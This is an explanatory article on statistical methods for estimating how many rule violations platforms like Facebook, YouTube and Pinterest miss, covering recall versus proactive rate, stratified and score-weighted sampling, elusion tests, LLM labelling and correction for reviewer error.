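# Estimating how many violations go undetected, on online platforms and in deployed AI models

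## What enforcement statistics leave out

Online platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit publish rules on what users may post, and they remove or hide some of the material that breaks those rules. They also publish how many posts they took down, how many accounts they closed, and what share of the violating material their software found before anybody complained. Most of these figures describe what the platform caught. The amount it missed is harder to know, since a platform keeps no log of violations it never noticed. The usual way to estimate it is to draw a random sample of what is on the platform, have people check every item, and scale up. AI developers have begun to apply similar methods to the behaviour of their released models.

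A violation is an item or action that breaks the written policy in force, whether or not anyone notices. The number of violations therefore depends on the policy as well as on what users do. If a company narrows its hate speech rule, the number falls even if the posts stay the same.

### How a platform enforces its rules

Most enforcement starts with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to score how likely a new post is to break a given rule. The platform sets thresholds, and what happens to a post depends on which ones its score passes. Naomi Nix and Lauren Etter described how this worked at Facebook in a Bloomberg article that Daily Maverick carried in October 2021. The system deleted some offending posts automatically. In other cases it demoted suspected hate speech, so that fewer people saw it, and sent it to human reviewers for a final decision.

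Platforms also learn of violations through user reports, which are the main source for some rules. On the press call for Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q3 2021* (2021), Guy Rosen, then the company's vice president of integrity, said that reviewers often cannot tell bullying from a joke between friends without knowing the people involved. In some cases, the company therefore waits for a report from the person targeted before it removes anything.

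Raising the threshold for automatic deletion spares more harmless posts but lets more violations through. Facebook set its threshold high. Rosen argued in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that a lower one would delete more posts by people who were describing hate speech they had suffered, or condemning it. Facebook's users may have preferred a different balance. According to Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021), users around the world told the company in a survey that mistaken removals were the least of their concerns.

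### Precision, recall and the proactive rate

The figures in this example are invented. In one quarter, users of a platform publish 10 million posts, of which 50,000 break the rules. The platform removes 2,100 posts, and 100 of those turn out to be harmless.

| | Violating | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Removed** | 2,000 (true positives) | 100 (false positives) | 2,100 |
| **Left up** | 48,000 (false negatives) | 9,949,900 (true negatives) | 9,997,900 |
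| **Total** | 50,000 | 9,950,000 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged units that are violations. Here the flagged units are the removed posts, so precision is 2,000 out of 2,100, or about 95%. Recall is the share of all violations that the enforcement system catches, which is 2,000 out of 50,000, or 4%. The miss rate is one minus recall, or 96%. Prevalence is the share of all units that are violations, caught or not, which is 50,000 out of 10 million, or 0.5%.

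Calculating the proactive rate also requires knowing who found each post first. Suppose the classifier found 1,940 of the 2,000 violating posts before any user reported them, and 97 of the 100 harmless ones. Meta's *Proactive rate* defines the rate as the content the company found and acted on before users reported it, divided by all the content it acted on. Here that is 2,037 out of 2,100, or 97%. The platform can report this rate while catching 4% of violations because the calculation leaves out the 48,000 violating posts it missed, shown in the bottom left cell of the table.

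The proactive rate can also change for reasons unrelated to how well the classifier works. Meta gives the example of spammers who share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. If the company spots the link before any user reports it, the rate rises during the attack and falls afterwards, though the technology is the same. A fall in user reports can also raise the rate. If reports on the invented platform had led to a third as many removals, the proactive rate would have risen to 99% and recall would have fallen to 3.9%. Ars Technica, drawing on internal documents, reported that Facebook deliberately made reporting harder around 2019. One of the employees who wrote up the change admitted, "We may have moved the needle too far," and a spokesman said the company had since removed some of the obstacles to reporting.

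The proactive rate can also fall because of a policy change, even if the classifiers are as good as before. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would wait for user reports before acting on less harmful content, according to the digital rights group SMEX.

Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is no better a guide. The invented platform's accuracy is 99.5%, but a platform that removed nothing would score the same, because nearly every post is harmless. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the word. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argued that regulators should read it as precision and recall. They built a crude filter from ten keywords and ran it over 1.7 million comments from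 news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter removed 57,000 comments and was nearly 95% accurate, but its precision was 58% and its recall 33%, so it missed two thirds of the toxic comments.

A metric with a familiar name may also have an unfamiliar formula. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) use "enforcement precision" for the share of all content that the company removed by mistake, which was less than 0.1% in a quarter when people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content. Ordinary precision would divide by removals instead. On the invented platform, Meta's figure would have been 0.02% even if all 2,100 removals had been mistakes.

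### Facebook's three numbers in 2021

The gap between the proactive rate and recall became the subject of a public dispute in October 2021. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied tens of thousands of internal documents before she left, and her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, including one about hate speech.

Facebook's published proactive rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% when the company began reporting it to over 97% by the autumn of 2021, according to Rosen. In March of that year, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told Congress that AI did more than 95% of the hate speech takedowns. Many people missed that this was a share of takedowns. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* collected press reports that presented the figure as a share of all hate speech, including one in Fast Company that said Facebook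 removed 95% of hate content before anyone saw it.

Facebook's internal estimates suggested that it acted on only a small share of violating content. "We may action as little as 3-5% of hate," employees wrote in a 2021 study quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower*, and they put the figure for violence and incitement at about 0.6%. Another internal author estimated that Facebook deleted under 5% of the hate speech on the platform and thought even that optimistic, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. A senior engineer estimated 2% in 2019 and expected that it would be very difficult to get beyond 10–20% without a major change of strategy. CNN (2021) attributed the low rates to there being too much material for human reviewers and to the content depending too much on context for algorithms to judge.

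According to Ars Technica, Facebook made these estimates by running its AI tools on a sample of posts, having human moderators check the results, and scaling up from the fraction the tools missed.

Haugen told British legislators on 25 October that Facebook calculated its published fraction by dividing the hate speech its "robots" caught by that same amount plus what users reported and the company took down. She said one would expect the fraction to be the hate speech Facebook caught divided by all the hate speech that exists (UK Parliament, *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill*, 2021).

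Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the low internal figure covered only automatic removal and left out posts that the company demoted or took down after human review. This is a fair point about recall, since a post that a reviewer deletes has been caught. It is unclear how much including these posts would raise the figure, and the company declined to tell Bloomberg what percentage of hate speech it demoted. The Wall Street Journal text in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* describes the March 2021 estimate as covering automated systems, which agrees with Stone. But an internal passage that Kissane reproduced says "we miss 95% of violating hate speech", which seems to describe Facebook's enforcement as a whole. There is good evidence that the automated systems had very low recall, but the public record does not settle the figure for automated systems and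 human reviewers together.

Rosen also replied that critics had picked the wrong measure. He conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", and said that the company judged itself by prevalence, which for hate speech was about 0.05%, or 5 views in every 10,000, after falling by almost half in three quarters. (In November the company reported 0.03% for the third quarter.) Facebook measures prevalence in views because it reasons that content does harm by being seen. It samples views and labels whether the content seen broke its rules, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one.

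### How all three can be true

Each of the three numbers is a fraction, and no two of them share a denominator.

| Figure | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate, over 97% | Hate speech that Facebook found before a user reported it | Hate speech that Facebook acted on |
| Internal estimate, 3–5% | Hate speech that Facebook removed (on Stone's account, automatically) | All hate speech on the platform |
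| Prevalence, about 0.05% | Views of hate speech | Views of all content |

Reports of the internal estimate also differ on its unit. The complaint refers to hate speech "posted", while in the Journal's text the removed posts account for 3% to 5% of *views* of hate speech. The share of posts and the share of views would differ if the posts Facebook removed had more or fewer views, on average, than the ones it missed.

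The invented platform can produce all three numbers at once. It already has a proactive rate of 97% and a recall of 4%. Suppose now that it served 960 million views in the quarter, and that the 48,000 violating posts left up drew ten views each, because the platform demoted many of them. That makes 480,000 violating views, which is 0.05% of the total. (The sum ignores any views of the 2,000 removed posts before they came down.)

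If the platform had removed none of the violating posts, and the extra 2,000 had also drawn ten views each, prevalence would have been 0.052%. At this level of recall, removal hardly affects prevalence. Prevalence is low because most posts are harmless and few people see the harmful ones. So Rosen was right that prevalence also reflects demotion, which a count of removals leaves out. That does not mean a prevalence of 0.05% refutes an estimate of 3–5%. Even Ranking Digital Rights (2021), a research group that harshly criticized Facebook's conduct, called the company's public and internal claims "not technically contradictory".

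### How much remains, what share, and which items

Much of the disagreement came from treating three separate questions as one: how much harm remains on the platform, what share of violations the platform misses, and which items it misses.

Prevalence is meant to estimate how much violating content remains, using a random sample. The estimate depends on the sample's labellers being able to recognise violations. Whether views of violating content are a good measure of harm is a separate dispute.

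Estimating the share of violations missed also requires a count of the violations the platform caught. The hypothetical platform would not know that 50,000 of its posts were violations, but it could check a sample of its 2,100 removals and find that about 2,000 were correct. It could then check a sample of the posts still up and find that about 0.48% of them broke the rules. That is about 48,000 of the 9,997,900 posts still up, so recall, the share of violations caught, is 2,000 divided by 2,000 plus 48,000, or 4%. Wei and colleagues recommended essentially this procedure. For their keyword filter, estimating the toxic share of the surviving comments to within 20% would have placed recall between 29% and 38%. Both counts must be in the same unit, so an outsider cannot calculate recall from Facebook's published figures, which count removals in pieces of content and measure prevalence in views.

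A sample can be used to estimate how many violations were missed, but it identifies only the ones it contains. If 5 in every 10,000 views are of violating posts, a team that labels 10,000 views will find about five. It can take those posts down and estimate that hundreds of thousands of similar views took place, but it can't locate them. Plumb (2019), in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, reported that the outside experts whom Facebook had asked to review its metrics compared prevalence to the way law enforcement authorities measure crime. A household survey can show that burglars broke into far more homes than the police heard about, but the only burgled homes it can identify are those of the people who answered.

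A platform needs a better detector to find more violating items, and labelled samples can help train one. Facebook was paying people to label a hundred thousand items, training a classifier on them and automatically deleting content at 95% precision. According to an internal memo quoted in Kissane, this was "never going to make much of a dent".

A monitor of an AI model is a system, usually another language model, that reads the model's activity and flags suspected misbehaviour. Its flags cover only what it caught, so a developer, like a platform, can't tell from them alone how much misbehaviour remains, what share the monitor misses or which sessions it missed.

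## Drawing a random sample of content or activity

To find out what its classifiers miss, a platform has to label some of the material they didn't flag. It can label a few thousand items a day, or perhaps a hundred thousand with a language model, while its users generate billions of views. Estimating the total from so few labels requires a probability sample, in which every unit has a known, non-zero chance of selection. These chances can differ, because the platform can correct for them afterwards.

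### Views, posts, accounts or users

The platform must first decide what counts as one unit, such as a post, a view or a user. Suppose a small site hosts 1,000 posts, 10 of which break the rules. In one day its 5,000 users view posts 100,000 times, and 50 of those views are of violating posts. Prevalence is 1% of posts but 0.05% of views. The share of users who saw a violation is 1% if 50 people had one of those views each, but 0.02% if one person went looking for such posts and had all 50.

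Meta, YouTube and Pinterest all measure prevalence in views. Meta assumes that harm is proportional to the number of views. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) argues for using views by comparing two videos that YouTube removes within 24 hours, one with 100 views and the other with a million. A metric based on removal speed would treat them the same. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Pinterest, an image-sharing site, and defines prevalence as the share of a day's views that went to violating content.

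Views are the wrong unit to sample for some violations. For fake accounts, Meta samples the accounts active in the past month and labels each as fake or not, because it assumes a fake account does harm even if nobody sees it. A sample of views also doesn't measure how exposure is spread across people. Dobi and colleagues describe another metric, user reach, which is the share of a day's users who saw at least one violation. One way to estimate it is to sample users and then sample views from each user's history, but they left the details to future work.

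Platforms also have to define a view. Meta records a view when a post appears on a user's screen, and it counts a post with several photos as one view unless the user clicks to enlarge a photo. Its reviewers check the whole post, even if the sampled view showed only part of it. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) defines a view as one person watching a video for any length of time. *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop* (Mendez, 2026) reported that YouTube announced a change in how it counts views in August 2026. According to *The truth about the change in YouTube view counts* (Weinstein, 2026), the public counter would now go up even if someone saw a fraction of a second of a video. This may not affect YouTube's prevalence figure, since Barnett's definition already included views of any length. But if a platform started including very short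 views in its prevalence metric, the figure could change without any change in what people post.

AI developers also have to choose whether to count individual actions or whole transcripts (the records of sessions). If a model takes 200 actions in a session and one breaks the rules, 0.5% of the actions are violations, but the whole transcript counts as a violation.

### Simple random sampling

The simplest design gives every view the same chance of selection. The estimate is the share of sampled views that are violations. Its standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically strays from the truth by luck of the draw, is

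√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true prevalence and n is the number of views in the sample. The size of the platform does not appear in the formula, so a sample of 4,000 is about as informative for a billion views as for a million.

If the true prevalence is 0.2%, a sample of 4,000 views will contain about 8 violations, and the standard error is 0.071 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 0.14 points, so an estimate of 0.2% would be compatible with a true prevalence of roughly 0.06% to 0.34%.

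Adding labels reduces the error slowly, because the error falls with the square root of the sample size. To measure a prevalence of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points, a platform would need about 96,000 labels, most of them for obviously harmless views.

### Stratified sampling at YouTube

A platform can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by sampling more heavily where violations are more likely. In stratified sampling, it divides all views into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. It then multiplies the violating share in each stratum by that stratum's share of all views, and adds up the results. Meta does this for some types of violation. For example, it says that if people saw more violations in Groups than in Feed, it would sample views in Groups at a higher rate.

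YouTube forms its strata from classifier scores. Its prevalence metric, the Violative View Rate, estimates the percentage of views that go to videos that break its Community Guidelines. Google paid Arnold Barnett, a professor of statistics at MIT, to review the method. He endorsed the sampling design and the statistics after speaking to YouTube's staff and reading internal documents. He did not have the underlying data or code, and he did not evaluate the classifier or the quality of the human review that produces the labels.

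The classifier gives each video a score between 0 and 1. YouTube has several classifiers, and the one it uses here is designed to flag videos broadly. Four of the five strata are ranges of this score, from lowest to highest risk. The fifth holds views of videos without a score, such as videos uploaded shortly before the sampling. YouTube draws views at random within each stratum, and a trained reviewer checks the video for each view drawn.

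Barnett tested the design on an invented population of views similar to YouTube's, with a true rate of 0.2% and a day's sample of 4,000. The last column below follows from his figures.

| Stratum | Share of views | Violating share | Views sampled | Violations expected in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.50% | 828 | 4.1 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1.0% | 584 | 5.8 |
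| High risk | 1% | 5.0% | 256 | 12.8 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | 100% | 0.20% | 4,000 | 24.4 |

The stratified sample contains about 24 violations, three times as many as a simple random sample of the same size. The raw share of violations in the sample is 0.6%, three times too high, but weighting the strata by their share of views gives the correct 0.2% on average. The weighted estimate has a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for simple random sampling. A simple random sample would need about 6,900 views to be as precise.

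A standard rule sets each stratum's sample size in proportion to its share of views multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the violating share in that stratum. Strata with more views get more labels, and so do strata whose violating share is closer to 50%, because their estimates have more random error for a given sample size.

Nearly all of the gain comes from this unequal allocation. If YouTube kept the five strata but sampled each in proportion to its share of views, the standard deviation would be 0.070 points, hardly better than with no strata. Finer strata don't help much either. When Barnett split each of the four scored strata in two, the standard deviation fell only to 0.052.

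To apply the rule, a platform needs the violating share in each stratum, which is what it is trying to measure. YouTube starts from a guess and revises the sample sizes every day, using the rates it found in each stratum over the previous 90 days. If violations become more common among low-scoring videos, YouTube will draw more of its sample from them. Barnett suggested that YouTube consider a 30-day window, since a 90-day average reacts slowly when rates change fast.

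YouTube samples thousands of views a day and combines the daily estimates into a quarterly one, giving more weight to days with more views. From the first quarter of 2020 to the first quarter of 2021, the quarterly rates were between 0.17% and 0.20%, with margins of 0.015 points in the first two quarters and 0.010 in the last three. The test population gives much the same precision. Averaging 91 independent days, each with a standard deviation of 0.054 points, produces a 95% margin of 0.011. (Barnett's conclusion puts the rate at "about 0.01%", which must be a slip, as it contradicts his own table.)

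The rate has since roughly halved. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*, which leaves out spam, shows a range of 0.63–0.72% for the last quarter of 2017, 0.16–0.18% for the first quarter of 2021 and 0.08–0.09% for the last quarter of 2024. In its December 2025 risk report, Google put the rate at around 0.1%.

The rate may have changed partly because Google keeps revising its measurement method and its rules. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, stricter rules on gambling content in early 2025 raised the rate slightly.

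### Score-weighted sampling at Pinterest

Pinterest does not divide content into strata. It gives every item its own chance of selection. Each day it takes all the items that had at least one view and calculates a weight for each:

w = Cᵛ × (sᵍ + e)

C is the number of views the item had that day, and s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The exponents v and g set how strongly views and score affect the weight. The small positive constant e keeps the weight above zero however low the score is. If an item has no score yet, Pinterest assigns one, such as the day's median.

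When v and g are both 0, every item is equally likely to be selected. When v is 1 and g is 0, an item's chance of selection is proportional to its views. Pinterest sets both to 1 in production, so an item with twice the views or twice the score is about twice as likely to enter the sample.

An item's draw probability, q, is its weight, w, divided by the sum of all the weights. Pinterest's program draws the sample in one pass through the items, so it doesn't have to hold tens of millions of them in memory. For each item, it picks a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −log(U)/w, and keeps the items with the smallest results. Items with larger weights tend to have smaller results, so they are more likely to be kept.

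A language model then labels each sampled item, with Y = 1 for a violation and Y = 0 otherwise. The estimate is a ratio of two sums over the sample:

estimated prevalence = Σ(C × Y / q) ÷ Σ(C / q)

The numerator estimates the number of violating views, and the denominator estimates the total number of views. Dividing by q corrects for oversampling risky items. For example, an item with a tenth of the usual chance of selection counts ten times as much when it is selected. At Pinterest's settings, the views also cancel, so each sampled item counts in proportion to 1/s if we ignore e.

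In a hypothetical example, a platform's content gets a million views in a day. Each piece of content scores either 0.01 or 0.5, and the platform samples 1,490 items.

| | Score 0.01 | Score 0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Violating views | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Total weight (views × score) | 9,900 | 5,000 | 14,900 |
| Items expected in sample | 990 | 500 | 1,490 |
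| Violations expected in sample | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| What each item counts (1/s) | 100 | 2 | |

About 6.8% of the sampled items are violations. The weighted estimate is (1 × 100 + 100 × 2) ÷ (990 × 100 + 500 × 2), or 300 ÷ 100,000, which equals the true prevalence of 0.3%.

This sample contains about a hundred violations, while a simple random sample of 1,490 views would contain four or five. Even so, the standard error falls only from 0.14 percentage points to 0.10. A third of the estimate depends on the single low-scoring violation. If the sample contained no low-scoring violations, the estimate would be 0.2%, and if it contained two, 0.4%.

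Dobi and colleagues track this problem with the effective sample size, a standard measure of how much information remains once some items count more than others:

effective sample size = (Σa)² ÷ Σa², where a = C / q

If every item counts the same, it equals the number of items in the sample. In the example, it is about 1,010 out of 1,490.

The effective sample size can be much lower, for example 58 if the platform raises the exponent g from 1 to 2 to find more violations. The sample will then contain about 287 violations, but only about 57 of its 1,490 items will be low-scoring, and each of those will count 2,500 times as much as a high-scoring one. In roughly 94 samples out of 100, none of the low-scoring items will be a violation, and the estimate will be near 0.2%. In most of the other samples, one of them will be, and the estimate will jump to about 1.9%. The estimates average 0.3%, so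 the method is still unbiased, but the estimate from any given day is close to useless.

The same thing happened in Pinterest's simulations, though at a higher exponent because the scores were more spread out. Dobi and colleagues created 300,000 artificial items, 0.5% of them violating, and repeatedly drew samples of 10,000. Raising the exponent g from 0 to 1 increased the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. Raising g to 2 narrowed the interval by about a further 15%, but cut the effective sample size to 8% of the actual one. With g at 4, a fifth of the sample was violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with g at 1. They advise teams to choose the smallest exponent that yields enough violations to work with.

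Over a year of daily production runs, Pinterest found 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violations in its samples for three unnamed policy areas when it weighted by the score as well as views, rather than by views alone. The gain in precision is smaller than those ratios. In the simulation, nearly four times as many violations made the interval a little over half as wide. Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how wide its production intervals are.

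For each item in its daily sample, Pinterest records how many views came from each country and how many came from search rather than the home feed. It can then estimate prevalence for any of these segments without drawing another sample, although the estimates for small segments have wide intervals.

### Why a poor score widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate

Using a classifier to measure what classifiers miss may seem odd, since one might expect errors in its scores to make the estimate wrong too.

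The estimate is safe because the score affects only an item's chance of selection, and the formula then divides by that chance. A reviewer decides whether the item is a violation. If the classifier gives a harmful post a score of 0.01, the post will rarely enter the sample, but when it does, it will stand for many others like it. Across repeated samples, the two effects cancel. (Strictly speaking, a ratio of two estimates has a small bias of its own, which matters only when the effective sample size is tiny.)

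A poor score makes the estimate less precise, because the platform labels more harmless items that the classifier wrongly rated as risky, and the sample contains fewer violations. Dobi and colleagues tested this by making the simulated scores worse at separating violations from harmless items. The interval became 27% wider with a moderately degraded score and 63% wider with a severely degraded one, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value. The effective sample size hardly changed, because its formula uses the weights but not the labels, so Pinterest also tracks how many violations each sample contains.

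These estimates are reliable only if every unit has some chance of selection. If the platform in the example sampled only content that scores above 0.1 to save money, it would estimate 2,000 violating views instead of 3,000, and a larger sample would only make it more confident in the wrong number. Pinterest's constant e and YouTube's "no score" stratum are meant to prevent such gaps.

Platforms deliberately exclude some content from their samples. Meta's prevalence figures cover the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, and exclude private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. The figures can't be used to estimate prevalence in the content they leave out.

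A platform can sample content with very low scores thinly, but it can't leave that content out. The violations that a classifier misses are, by definition, the ones that scored below the enforcement threshold. Looking just below the threshold is a reasonable way to find them quickly but a bad way to count them. In Barnett's test population, the high-risk stratum holds only a quarter of the violating views. The lowest-risk stratum holds a fifth of them because it is so large, even though only 1 in 2,000 of its views is a violation.

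### Estimating recall from what the platform left up

The recall estimate described earlier, based on a sample of removals and a sample of surviving posts, also has a margin of error. Suppose users publish a million items and the platform removes 2,000. A check of the removals shows a precision of 90%, so 1,800 were violations. The platform then draws a simple random sample of 10,000 from the 998,000 items left up, and reviewers find 5 violations.

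| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 2,000 × 90% | 1,800 |
| Violating share of items left up | 5 ÷ 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Violations missed | 998,000 × 0.05% | 499 |
| Recall | 1,800 ÷ (1,800 + 499) | 78% |

The 78% estimate is imprecise because it depends on only five violations found in a sample of 10,000. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.016% to 0.117%, so the number of missed violations could be anywhere from about 160 to 1,160, and recall anywhere from roughly 61% to 92%.

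Uncertainty about precision affects the estimate of recall far less. If the platform had checked only 200 removals and found 180 correct, precision could plausibly be between 85% and 94%, but the estimate of recall would range only from 77% to 79%. Extra labels should therefore go to the items left up. With 40,000 labels and 20 violations, the range for recall would narrow to about 70–86%. Stratifying the items left up by score, or weighting them as Pinterest does, could narrow it further with the same number of labels. All of these ranges assume that reviewers label every item correctly.

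Lawyers have used the same procedure for years and call it the elusion test. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search a huge collection of emails and other files and hand over the relevant ones, and software or keyword searches often do most of the sorting. An elusion test takes a random sample of the documents that are due to be neither handed over nor reviewed by a person, and uses it to estimate how many of those documents are relevant. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II* explains that the rarer relevant documents are, the more work it takes to sample enough of them for a useful estimate of recall. This is one reason elusion tests have become popular.

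Courts have accepted elusion tests. In a 2018 case involving the City of Rockford, a federal magistrate judge in Illinois required one and found the burden reasonable, although the parties had agreed to search by keyword rather than with predictive software, according to e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)*. In a 2023 patent dispute over a neck-worn fan, the parties agreed to an order requiring the plaintiff to redo part of its document production and run an elusion test, according to Sidley.

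A low elusion rate, like low prevalence, does not by itself mean high recall. A platform that removed nothing could have the same 0.05% elusion rate as the platform above, but its recall would be zero.

ACEDS warns that the test can also bias reviewers if they know that every document they see has already been judged irrelevant. A platform runs the same risk if it sends reviewers only the posts its classifiers passed. It could reduce that risk by mixing in removed posts without marking them.

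## Labelling the sample and correcting for reviewer error

A random sample gives a good estimate only if reviewers label it correctly. When violations are rare, wrongly flagging one harmless item in a thousand can double the estimate.

### How reviewers produce a label

A reviewer compares each sampled item with the written policy and marks it as violating or not. No policy settles every case, so two careful reviewers may disagree. Meta says the people who label its samples miss some violations and mark some non-violating items as violating. It may therefore have two people review an item and ask a third to break the tie if they disagree.

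This would work extremely well if reviewers made their mistakes independently. If each reviewer recognised 90% of violations and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless items, a majority of three would then recognise 97% of violations and wrongly flag about three harmless items in a million. But some items are hard for everyone, and if the first two reviewers misread the policy in the same way, they will agree and nobody will call in the third. The ranges Meta publishes around its prevalence figures express sampling uncertainty, so they don't cover such mistakes.

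*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy with the people who write the policy at the top. Below them are highly trained specialists, who label a reference set called the Golden Set. Ordinary reviewers and language models are at the bottom because their labels are cheap but less reliable. Pinterest scores them by how well their labels match the specialists' labels on the Golden Set. Before Pinterest enforces a policy change, the specialists relabel the set under the new rule to see which kinds of content it newly prohibits or allows.

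Pinterest also measures how often reviewers agree with each other. The raw percentage would be a poor guide for rare violations, since two reviewers who each flagged 0.1% of items at random would agree on 99.8% of them. Pinterest uses Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two reviewers who labelled at random would have a kappa of about 0, and two who always agreed would have a kappa of 1. A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are correct. If reviewers agree with each other but not with the specialists, Tian and colleagues suspect that the reviewers all misunderstand the policy in the same way and need retraining on that point.

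### Language models as reviewers

Pinterest used to measure prevalence with the majority vote of three human reviewers. It now gives a language model the item, a description of the policy and a prompt, and the model returns a label with a short reason. According to Tian and colleagues, this cut the cost by a factor of more than 30 and the turnaround time by a factor of 10.

Before Pinterest launches a metric, it compares the model's labels with the specialists' labels and with the majority vote of three people. Afterwards, it sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. It also tests the model on new additions to the reference set, to check how well the model handles new kinds of content. Finally, it reruns the model on an old version of the set. If that score changes, something has gone wrong in the system, because neither the items nor the model should have changed.

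Dobi and colleagues compared several models with a single trained human reviewer who was not a specialist. The table shows how far each model's results differ from that person's, in percentage points, treating the specialists' labels as correct. Sensitivity, which Pinterest calls recall, is the share of true violations that the reviewer labels as violating.

| Reviewer | Sensitivity, policy area A | False positive rate, area A | Sensitivity, area B | False positive rate, area B |
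|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three model calls | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

The models' sensitivity varied by 18 points in area A and by almost 16 in area B. Pinterest doesn't publish the human baseline, but if it were 85% in area A, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 would have recognised 71% of violations and Gemini 3.1 Pro 89%. A platform that switched from Claude to Gemini would find a quarter more of the violations in its sample even if nothing had changed on the platform. Dobi and colleagues therefore insist on a new check against the reference set whenever the model changes.

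An F1 score close to a human's is weak evidence that a model is fit to measure something rare, because the score combines precision and recall into one number and can hide a high false positive rate. Dobi and colleagues say that Pinterest's model labels came within about 3.2% of human accuracy and within 0.5% of the human F1 score. They take these figures from Tian and colleagues, where the figures match the results for GPT-4.1 on adult content. In that test, GPT-4.1's false positive rate was 20 points higher than the human reviewer's, but its F1 score hardly suffered because it also found more of the true violations. The test may overstate the problem in production, since it used deliberately difficult items, and Pinterest combines several labels in production and has since moved to newer models.

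### How errors change the measured rate

Two kinds of items end up with a violating label: true violations that the reviewer recognises, and harmless items that the reviewer wrongly flags. If r is the reviewer's sensitivity and f the false positive rate, then

measured rate = r × prevalence + f × (1 − prevalence)

Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1%, r is 0.9 and f is 0.1%. In a million views, the labels would come out like this:

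| | Views | Labelled as violating |
|---|---|---|
| Violating | 1,000 | 900 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 999 |
| **Total** | 1,000,000 | 1,899 |

Even though the reviewer judges 99.9% of harmless items correctly, the measured rate is 0.19%, almost twice the true rate, and more than half of the flagged views are harmless.

False positives cause most of the error because there are 999 harmless views for every violating one. Missed violations can lower the measured rate by at most the true rate. A more sensitive reviewer would make this estimate slightly worse, since raising r to 1 would raise the measured rate from 0.19% to 0.20%. Lowering r to 0.5 would bring it closer to the truth, at 0.15%, because the two errors partly cancel. Halving f while leaving r unchanged would lower it to 0.14%. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to produce as few false positives as possible while keeping sensitivity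 acceptable.

At these error rates, missed violations and false positives cancel out when prevalence is about 1%. Above that level, the measured rate is too low. For example, a true prevalence of 10% would be measured as 9.1%.

False positives also make progress look smaller than it is. If the platform in the example halved its true prevalence to 0.05%, the measured rate would fall from 0.19% to 0.145%, a drop of less than a quarter. A rise in f would increase the measured rate just as a rise in violations would. Pinterest therefore treats sudden increases as suspect until it has relabelled the same items and had specialists check the flagged items that affect the estimate most. According to Dobi and colleagues, most wrongly flagged items are borderline material, so an inflated figure may still reflect content that is unpleasant for users, even though it overstates the prevalence of what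 the policy forbids.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the platform knows r and f, it can work backwards from the measured rate. The equation above is the same as

measured rate = f + (r − f) × prevalence

Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by (r − f) gives

prevalence = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. It works whether the reviewer is a blood test, a person or a language model, as long as r and f differ. If they are equal, the reviewer flags violations and harmless items at the same rate, and the measured rate contains no information about prevalence.

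With the right error rates, the correction recovers the truth exactly. But it is very sensitive to f:

| Assumed f | Calculation | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% (correct) | (0.1899% − 0.10%) ÷ (0.9 − 0.0010) | 0.10% |
| 0.15% | (0.1899% − 0.15%) ÷ (0.9 − 0.0015) | 0.04% |
| 0.20% | (0.1899% − 0.20%) ÷ (0.9 − 0.0020) | −0.01% |

Overestimating f by 0.05 percentage points more than halves the estimate, and overestimating it by 0.1 percentage points makes the estimate negative. An error in r matters much less. If the platform took r to be 0.8 instead of 0.9, the corrected prevalence would be 0.11%.

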